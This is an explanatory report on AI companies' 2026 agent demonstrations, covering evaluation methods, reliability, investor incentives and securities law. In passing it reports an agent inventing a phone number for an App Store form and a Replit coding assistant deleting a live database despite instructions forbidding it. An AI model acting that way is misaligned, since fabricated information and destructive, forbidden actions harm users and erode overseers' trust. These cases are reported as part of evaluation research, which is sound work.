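# AI companies' demonstrations of agent capability: commercial incentives, investor narratives and independent evidence

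## What an agent demonstration is and who publishes it

An agent demonstration is a published account of work done by AI agents, usually released with what they made. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools. The model looks at the state of the work, picks an action such as editing a file or running a program, gets the result, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or runs out of time or money, without a person directing each step. In 2026 AI companies published several such projects, including a C compiler from Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), a web browser from Cursor (which sells a code editor), and a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. These projects are advertising as well as evidence about what agents can do.

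As of December 2026, agents can write software. The strongest models finish tasks that would take a human expert about a working week, according to new measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Agents remain weaker at work that requires judgement and can't be marked by a program, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How much any one demonstration adds to these findings depends on what kind of evidence it is and who produced it.

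### Agents, harnesses and ports

A model by itself only produces text. The software that gives it tools, tasks, memory and feedback is called the harness (some researchers say "scaffold"). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together. So when a company reports that its model built a browser, the result depended partly on the harness, and a customer using the same model with a simpler harness may get worse results.

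A bad harness can also make a good model look weak, which is a problem for evaluators. Before running the real test for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix spurious failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a different model in its maker's own harness, to see whether the first harness explained the agents' failures. Nearly all the failures recurred.

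A port is a rewrite of an existing program in another programming language that keeps its behaviour. Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, so an agent can check its work by giving both programs the same input and comparing the outputs. Programmers call a known-good program used this way an oracle. A port may also come with an existing test suite, a set of automatic checks the program must pass, which people may have spent years building.

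### Why companies choose software

Tests are the main reason. An agent writes some code, the harness runs the test suite and returns any error messages, and the agent tries again. This loop can run all night unattended. The Anthropic guide says code can be graded simply by whether it runs and the tests pass, and contrasts this with research reports, where experts may disagree about what counts as thorough.

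Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. This is much easier when a computer can judge whether the model has succeeded, which Newsroom America gives as the reason for the large gains in coding and mathematics. Software demonstrations therefore tend to show agents doing the kind of work they do best, and a reader who wants to know about legal work or management needs other evidence.

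The other attraction is that a company can publish the result. Anyone can download a code repository, try to build it and publicly report any failure, which gives people more opportunity to check the company's claims than most advertising does. People have reported problems with both the compiler and the browser, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites the projects' public issue trackers for their technical defects.

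Software can pass its tests without being good. A test suite covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. Passing it is weak evidence that people can maintain the code, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that agents may sacrifice that sort of quality. The reported cost of an agent's work can also leave out the human work that went into the tests. In February 2026 an engineer at Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare reported coverage of 94% of the framework's programming interface for about $1,100. But the original came with extensive tests, and Vite, an existing tool that the agents built on, supplied much of the functionality, so the $1,100 paid for only the last stage of a job that other people had started.

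### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often hundreds, that a program can usually mark. AI companies run benchmarks on their own models and advertise the scores. Universities and non-profits build many of the benchmarks and run them too. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, an agent tries to fix bugs reported in real open-source projects, and a fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. A high score means that the agent solved a large share of precisely specified tasks under the benchmark's conditions.

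METR's "time horizon" comes from a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR adds that its human testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would. Somebody who already knows the project would be faster.

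Benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task specified precisely enough to mark is also precise enough to train for, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Tasks and answers also leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. But an agent may also fail because it cannot pass a website's check for human users, or because nobody can afford to spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks.

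**Showcase projects.** A company that sells the model or the tool sets agents a single ambitious task and publishes the result. Its staff choose the task, build the harness, watch the run and write the account. Success means that the agents produced the artefact at least once, with that budget and whatever help the staff gave. The compiler project spent about $20,000 on model use, and a budget that large can bring out abilities that a benchmark would miss. Companies vary widely in how much more they disclose. An OpenAI employee reported that the company's Codex agent had worked for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but Kapoor and colleagues found no substantive analysis of what the finished tool could and could not do, and no outside evaluation of it.

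**Independent open-world evaluations.** An open-world evaluation tests agents on one or a few long, messy, realistic tasks, and people judge it by reading closely what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues, who coined the term, look at five things:

- whether the task takes place in a real setting with live users or services
- whether it would take a person days or weeks
- whether there are few enough tasks to inspect each one
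- whether people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test
- whether the verdict rests on the agent's logs more than on a single score

No single criterion decides whether a test is an open-world evaluation. The compiler and the browser also meet this standard, and Kapoor and colleagues list them as open-world evaluations. Their definition concerns method, but the weight of the evidence also depends on whether the testers sell the product they are testing.

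University groups, non-profits and government institutes run the independent demonstrations of agent capability. A success means that the task is feasible in something like real conditions, with any human help recorded. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, they counted five human interventions and attributed only one to the agent. They also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. Checking only whether the app was published would have missed this.

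Companies and their customers produce some evidence of agent capability by using agents in ordinary work on real products. Anthropic, for example, used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser, mainly to get the holes fixed. Success means that somebody relied on the output, which is a stricter test than a demonstration. It is often hard to tell how much the agents contributed, though, because people review and correct the work along the way.

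OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tries to measure this inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These are a company's estimates about its own product, but they are less flattering than a showcase because they count failures.

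### Who publishes

The companies that train models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish both benchmark scores and showcase projects. They have the most access to the models, including unreleased ones, and the most to gain from a good result.

Other companies sell tools or services and pay to use someone else's model. Cursor built its browser with hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Cloudflare's engineer used Claude. Their interest differs slightly from a model maker's, because they want to show what their own harnesses and engineers can do with a model that competitors can also use. The model's maker still gets publicity. The two groups overlap, since Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

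Outside evaluators, which do not sell the models or products being demonstrated, include the research organisation Epoch AI, the non-profit AI Digest, the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and academic groups such as the one around Kapoor at Princeton. Of the ten projects from 2025 and early 2026 that Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail, model companies ran or helped to run four, Cursor and Cloudflare ran one each, and AI Digest, Epoch AI and individual researchers ran the other four. They note that, across the field, often only the people who ran an experiment write it up.

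Evaluations can be more or less independent. Anthropic gave METR inside access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact anything that was not public. It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal, so readers know that evidence is missing. Evaluators without inside access don't have to accept redactions in return for it, but they still choose the tasks and interpret the logs, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their own choices and biases could shape their results.

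### Once and reliably

The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which engineers write as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. The Anthropic guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding on all of three attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%.

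A demonstration can hide a low success rate (*p*). An agent that manages a task one time in ten has about an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts, and a company needs only one success to make an announcement. Kirgis and colleagues raise this problem with AI-written research papers, where a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Even with no hidden failures, a single success is weak evidence of the rate, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any success rate above 5%.

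Companies know not to rely on a single run when they test their own products. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to block a code change because of one noisy run, and to track pass rates over many runs. METR runs each task six times. Even then, an average can hide whether an agent is reliable on the kind of work a customer needs done. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

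A single success can still be useful. A compiler, for example, only has to be written once. If the tests can tell a working version from a broken one, failed attempts only cost money, and pass@k is the right measure. A first success can also give early warning of something that will soon be cheap and common, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to look for the best case as well as the average. Reliability matters more when a company wants to hand its own program to agents or let them act where mistakes are hard to undo.

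In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it still works when its surroundings change slightly, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate, and average the scores over tasks. The score is zero if the agent succeeds half the time and one if it always succeeds or always fails, so it measures consistency separately from ability. Across 15 models released up to early 2026, they found that reliability had improved only slightly despite large gains in ability. Their examples of damage include a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database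 despite instructions forbidding it. In a showcase project, agents usually work on a new repository inside an isolated machine, so the same mistake would lose only a few hours of work and might be left out of the write-up.

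## How AI companies gain from impressive demonstrations

A demonstration such as the compiler or the browser can help a company win customers, investors, recruits and goodwill in government. How much it helps is hard to say, because companies often publish these projects around the time they release a new model or cut prices, which also brings in business. The incentives are easier to establish, since the finances of the largest companies are now partly public.

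### Customers

The most direct audience is programmers and the managers who buy tools for them. They read that agents wrote a working compiler, and many of them can try the same model on their own code the same day. Those who like it keep using it and pay the company for it.

Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and business customers usually pay by the token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses paying for what they consumed. A question to a chatbot might use a few thousand tokens, while a large showcase project can use billions, because the agents reread code and test results at every step for days or weeks. Publicizing such a project therefore also advertises heavy token use, and a customer who copies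 the method will buy far more tokens than one who only asks questions. The compiler's bill of about $20,000 equals 83 years of payments on a $20-a-month subscription, but it looks small beside the salaries of the engineers who might otherwise have written it.

When token prices fall, revenue rises only if customers use more tokens. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Agents that run for days are an obvious way to increase token use.

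Agents bring in revenue. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. But this is evidence about products that people used, not demonstrations. The demonstrations may have made little difference, and developers might have found the tools without them.

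Cursor's position shows why a company that sells tools might want a showcase of its own. 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of the company, reports an employee's claim that Cursor's purchases of model use supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in Cursor's early days. Anthropic then launched Claude Code, and developers began announcing on social media that they were cancelling Cursor and switching. By February 2026 Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. A company in that position has to persuade customers that its harness adds something to models they could rent directly, and the browser was an argument that it does.

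### Investors

Investors see a demonstration as a hint about future revenue. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors at that price are paying mostly for income the company doesn't have yet, so the price depends heavily on what they think agents will be able to do in a few years. Together with a private sale of shares, the offering raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), more than three times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any listing until 2027.

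Outsiders had few firm numbers until Anthropic filed for its listing. Morningstar's analyst was still waiting for audited earnings, the gross margin and the share of revenue from the largest customers. A public code repository was one of the few things an investor could check. Professional investors look at more than capability, though. PitchBook (2026), which scored Anthropic ahead of the listing, also assessed governance and looked for a credible plan to use several vendors after 2029, neither of which a compiler demonstrates.

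Some of Anthropic's investors also sell to it. Google and Nvidia were among seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of four firms to which Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion for computing. If the public comes to believe in agents, Alphabet gains both as a shareholder and as a supplier. SpaceX, whose AI business is another of the four, supplies computing to Anthropic and also owns Cursor, a rival to Claude Code. It completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on August 14 for $60 billion in stock, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

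### Recruits and governments

Demonstrations give engineers a technical account of a hard problem and some code to read, and a few of them apply for jobs. The company gets scarce staff, and may spend less cash on them because AI companies pay partly in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Applicants who believe that the company's agents will soon do much of the world's programming will value those shares more highly, so in this respect they are investors too. No one knows how many people have joined a company because of a demonstration.

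Officials may take an impressive demonstration as a sign that the technology matters to the economy or defence. They may buy it, ask the company for policy advice or look more kindly on its plans for data centres. They may also restrict it, since the case for regulating agents gets stronger as agents look more capable. Nolan noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic's filing to go public listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business. A compiler is fairly safe to show a government because it suggests economic value without alarming anybody. Demonstrations of hacking attract more official attention, but the company has less control over what officials do next.

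### Revenue and losses

An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before items such as interest and tax. Companies also publish "adjusted" results, which leave out some costs. Pay in shares is usually one of the costs left out.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
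| Operating result, second quarter | $974 million profit | $10.1 billion loss (adjusted) |
| Operating result, third quarter | $567 million loss | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic published its figures in an amended filing on November 2. OpenAI gave its figures to investors, and the press reported them about a week later. Their revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales of its models through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains. The adjusted margins are the closest to a like-for-like comparison of profitability, and they differ greatly.

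The claim that AI companies lose money is too simple for Anthropic, which made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss in the third. The company said the loss was mainly due to buying expensive computing at short notice. It would have made an operating profit in the third quarter too without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months is a poor measure of its performance, because about $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Much of this adjustment reflects convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, the company has to record a larger liability, but it doesn't pay anybody. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz,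 a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic is simply profitable, and points to its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

The disagreement is partly about whether research is optional. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on the computing that served them. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. A company that could stop developing models and still keep its customers would be very profitable. But if customers would leave within months for a better model, research is a cost of staying in business, and profits would be much smaller.

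In the third quarter, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue before share-based pay. Including that pay, its operating loss was at least $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar, though its cash need not have fallen by the same amount. The ratio has improved since 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, relays press reports that OpenAI's accounts for that year showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $1.60 per dollar. Still, the Wall Street Journal judged that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", as quoted by Dina in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

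Less is public about Anysphere. Its annualized revenue before the sale to SpaceX was reportedly $2.7 billion, but 鲍 describes persistently negative gross margins, meaning it spent more on serving customers than they paid, and repeated trouble raising money. Its revenue is now included in SpaceX's AI revenue, which was $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Gerut reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) that this figure also includes computing leases, so it gives little indication of whether Cursor makes money.

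Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown a lasting operating profit under ordinary accounting rules while also paying for the next generation of models and the computing it has promised to buy.

### What the commitments require

Anthropic has $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Those payments would add more than two years of revenue.

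Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. AP reported that $70 billion of its $895 billion in commitments falls due within 12 months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue. But the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. The later commitments will be harder to meet. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would need 13 years to take in $895 billion, even if it spent nothing on anything else. It would need about six years if revenue grew 25% a year, and less than three if revenue doubled every year. The commitments make sense only if revenue grows a great deal, as Anthropic told investors in its filing.

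A company with these commitments probably needs its agents to keep improving if it is to grow. Some growth could come from businesses that have barely started to use the present agents, but rivals are cutting prices and customers can compare models easily. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on a period when the practical quality of its models was weak relative to the competition. In the meantime, the company needs investors and large customers to believe that its agents will improve, and a good demonstration helps persuade them whether or not the improvement arrives.

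A showcase project costs almost nothing compared with these sums. Companies report costs of tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars at list price, the price an outside customer would pay. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $2,100 a second, so the compiler's $20,000 equaled nine to ten seconds of revenue. A model maker's own costs are lower than list price. If serving the compiler project cost the same fraction of list price as serving the average customer in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $3,000 on computing, and the researcher's time may well have cost more. Cursor had no such discount because it was paying for another company's model.

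Fifty attempts on the scale of the compiler would cost $1 million at list price, so an AI company could afford to attempt many projects before publishing one. This doesn't show that any company has done so.

### Incentives towards accuracy

Exaggeration can also harm a company. Customers can try a released model the same day, and most Anthropic customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. In June 2026 its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business, less than a single quarter's revenue. Mowshowitz notes that people disliked several of Anthropic's models that year, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right that this slowed Anthropic's growth, its demonstrations did not outweigh customers' own experience with the models.

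This makes it expensive to mislead people about how a released model handles everyday work. It is a much weaker restraint on claims about unreleased models, harnesses that nobody can buy, or projects that few customers would spend $20,000 to repeat. The restraint may also be weakening. Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel, so disappointed customers still have to pay.

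When its code is public, a company would be foolish to claim falsely that its compiler handles a program, because rivals and volunteers can test it. But outsiders can't tell how many earlier attempts failed, or how often a person stepped in, unless the company also publishes full logs. Cursor would benefit from showing that Claude Code is worse than its own product, but no company selling agents has a commercial reason to argue that agents in general are overrated. That argument is left to volunteers and academics, who have less money and less access.

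Engineers who sign a technical post put their reputations at risk. They will have to defend it to other engineers, including some future employers, so they have good reason not to invent results or hide a defect that any expert would quickly find. Concern for reputation is less likely to prevent omissions, which are harder to blame on any one person, or a misleading headline written by someone else. These engineers also often own shares. Oreskovic expected the listing to make billionaires of numerous Anthropic employees and early investors, so the people best placed to correct an inflated claim may also have the most to lose financially from doing so.

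Companies' own safety policies can also discourage them from exaggerating what their models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Declaring that a model has reached such a level can delay its release or limit who may use it, which also gives the company a reason to understate the abilities the policies cover. Most claims about compilers and browsers are unaffected because they fall outside the policies' thresholds. An exception is weeks of unsupervised programming, which might count as evidence that agents can automate AI research. A company then has reason to describe the same ability generously to customers and cautiously in its risk assessment, and readers can compare the two accounts.

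## How the case made to investors shapes public claims

The share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI depend mostly on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Nobody can check the forecast for years, so investors look for signs that it is coming true, and the companies supply figures and targets with dates. The same figures then reach the public through blog posts, interviews and the news.

### From forecast to milestone

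A small change in investors' beliefs can move a share price a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors give a company a 20% chance of being worth $5 trillion in a few years and an 80% chance of being worth $500 billion. Ignoring interest and risk, they should value it at $1.4 trillion today. An announcement that raised the chance of the higher value to 25% would add $225 billion. A company in this position has good reason to look for announcements that support the optimistic case.

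Before Anthropic's listing, PitchBook wrote that the company's $965 billion valuation "prices a specific path" and not a particular profit margin. Anthropic set out that path in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. From the S-1, Mowshowitz takes the core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The end point is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. To an investor, a figure for how much of Anthropic's programming Claude does is therefore a measure of progress on the business plan.

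Revenue figures can serve as milestones too. Private companies rarely publish full accounts, so for years outsiders relied on "annualized" or "run-rate" revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic announced a run-rate of over $5 billion with its September 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $183 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook put the run-rate at $47 billion and the valuation at $965 billion. The valuation depended partly on forecasts, but the business was also growing. Revenue had risen about ninefold and the valuation about fivefold, so investors were paying less per dollar of revenue than before.

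### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

In an amendment to its S-1 on November 2, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, he said at a Salesforce conference that this was already true within Anthropic. But in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic gave a lower figure for Claude's share, more than 80% as of May 2026. The figures may differ because the paper counts only code merged into the company's shared codebase, which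 excludes scripts that engineers use once and throw away. Still, anyone who heard only the conference claim would have dated the 90% milestone almost a year earlier than the company did in its S-1.

Claude could write nine-tenths of the code without doing nine-tenths of the engineering. The measure covers only who wrote the code, not who decided what to build, who reviewed the result or whether the code was worth having. A one-line fix that took a day of thought can count for less than a thousand lines of routine tests.

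Anthropic has published a more informative measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation on a scale proposed by Epoch AI. By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness, but the result is far less flattering than the code figure, and the two figures are for the same company, about a month apart.

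The 45-fold increase in volume is harder to interpret. If engineers still typed as much code as they did in 2024, their share would now be about one forty-fifth, or 2%, and Claude's would be about 98%. If Claude's share by volume were only just above 90%, the average engineer would be typing more than four times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe. So either Claude's share by volume is well above 90%, or Anthropic counts "contributions" differently from volume. Either way, the increase does not show that an engineer is 45 times as productive, because agents can produce code that nobody needed. The claim that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code is probably true, but it is weaker evidence for the business plan than it seems.

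### OpenAI's research intern

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal and kept the date for the second.

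OpenAI set the target of an "intern", decided what would count as one and announced that it had succeeded. This gave it a good deal of room to meet its deadline, since human interns vary enormously. The company estimates that its agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and often need help on longer ones. That sounds roughly like an intern, but the company could have used the same word if the share had been 30% or 70%.

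The 2028 target has the same problem. Outsiders could check it if it named the kinds of task, a success rate and a limit on human interventions, and if somebody other than OpenAI judged the results. Even a vague target has some value, though, because it tells the public what the company is trying to do, and the company will be embarrassed if it has nothing to show by March 2028. The target also affects what the company does, since managers have reason to direct staff and computing power towards whatever will let them say they have met it.

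### OpenAI's $70 billion

In September 2026 the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. Axios then reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure had been adjusted upward. According to its sources, the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, which is Anthropic's method and not OpenAI's usual one. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes on $30, the revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $30 under OpenAI's. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the service before the customer gets it.

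The adjusted figure is reasonable for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. It is misleading in a headline that doesn't mention the adjustment, because readers will compare it with OpenAI's earlier figures and see growth that partly comes from the change of method. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

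OpenAI was raising money at the time, seeking $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. That valuation is 20 times revenue if revenue is $70 billion, slightly below Anthropic's multiple at its listing, and 28 times if revenue is $50 billion. OpenAI therefore had a motive to prefer the larger revenue figure, but that doesn't show that the company planted it.

OpenAI has cut its fundraising targets to at most $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation because investor interest fell short of expectations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). PitchBook dates the company's filing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, to June 8. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.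 In September, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't rush, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, and its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

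### What a company may say before it sells shares

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares before it files a registration statement, such as an S-1. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, so publicity that stirs up interest in the shares can break the rule even if it never mentions a sale, a violation lawyers call gun-jumping. Rule 135 allows a short notice. Anthropic (2026) published one on June 1, when it submitted a confidential draft, and disclosed almost nothing except that it might sell common stock. After the public filing, a company may promote the shares, but written offers must follow the rules for a prospectus, the part of the S-1 that goes to buyers. The October notice from Anthropic (2026) accordingly explains where to get the prospectus and makes no claims about the quality of the business.

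Rule 169 makes a large exception to this restriction. A private company preparing to list may keep publishing factual business information of the kind it has regularly published, provided that it is meant for customers and suppliers and not for investors. Revenue forecasts don't qualify, but a technical post for programmers about what agents built fits much more easily. Anthropic published both *When AI builds itself* and its September measurements between submitting the draft and filing publicly, and both could interest investors without mentioning shares.

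Interviews can create legal risk for a company that is about to list its shares. In 2004, shortly before Google's listing, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders. Google responded by adding the whole interview to its registration statement, which made the company liable for material misstatements in the founders' casual remarks, even unintentional ones.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under a registration statement can sue if it contained a false statement of an important fact, or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, so they have a strong reason to question every number. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's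 *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states.

Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, covers false statements anywhere, including in a blog post, if they are connected with buying or selling securities. It applies to private companies too. But anyone suing under the rule must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and investors must normally also show that they relied on it. Omissions are even harder to punish. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates the part of the rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company that publishes one successful agent project and never mentions ten failures could therefore be within the law, unless its wording implied that the agents usually succeed.

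Courts also excuse puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In the video for Anthropic's investor roadshow, Amodei spoke of creating an "age of miracles" if the company gets things right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That phrase is too vague for an investor to win a lawsuit over it. But "Claude wrote over 90% of our code contributions in September" is a factual claim that can be checked against Anthropic's records.

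US law gives companies' forecasts partial protection. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects public companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the statements come with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove the company knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings because buyers have no record of the company's past forecasts. Courts still give forecasts in an S-1 some protection, because they give weight to specific warnings and treat sincere opinions more leniently than statements of fact. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

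Now that Anthropic is public, its later forecasts can qualify for protection under the 1995 Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, so it may make bolder ones. It also has to be more careful when describing what its products already do, because a false claim in a product announcement can move its share price and lead thousands of shareholders to sue.

### A threshold met by expectation

Successive versions of Anthropic's S-1 show the effect of these rules. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the pace of improvement has to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to greater acceleration. The policy applies should Anthropic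 "observe or expect" this.

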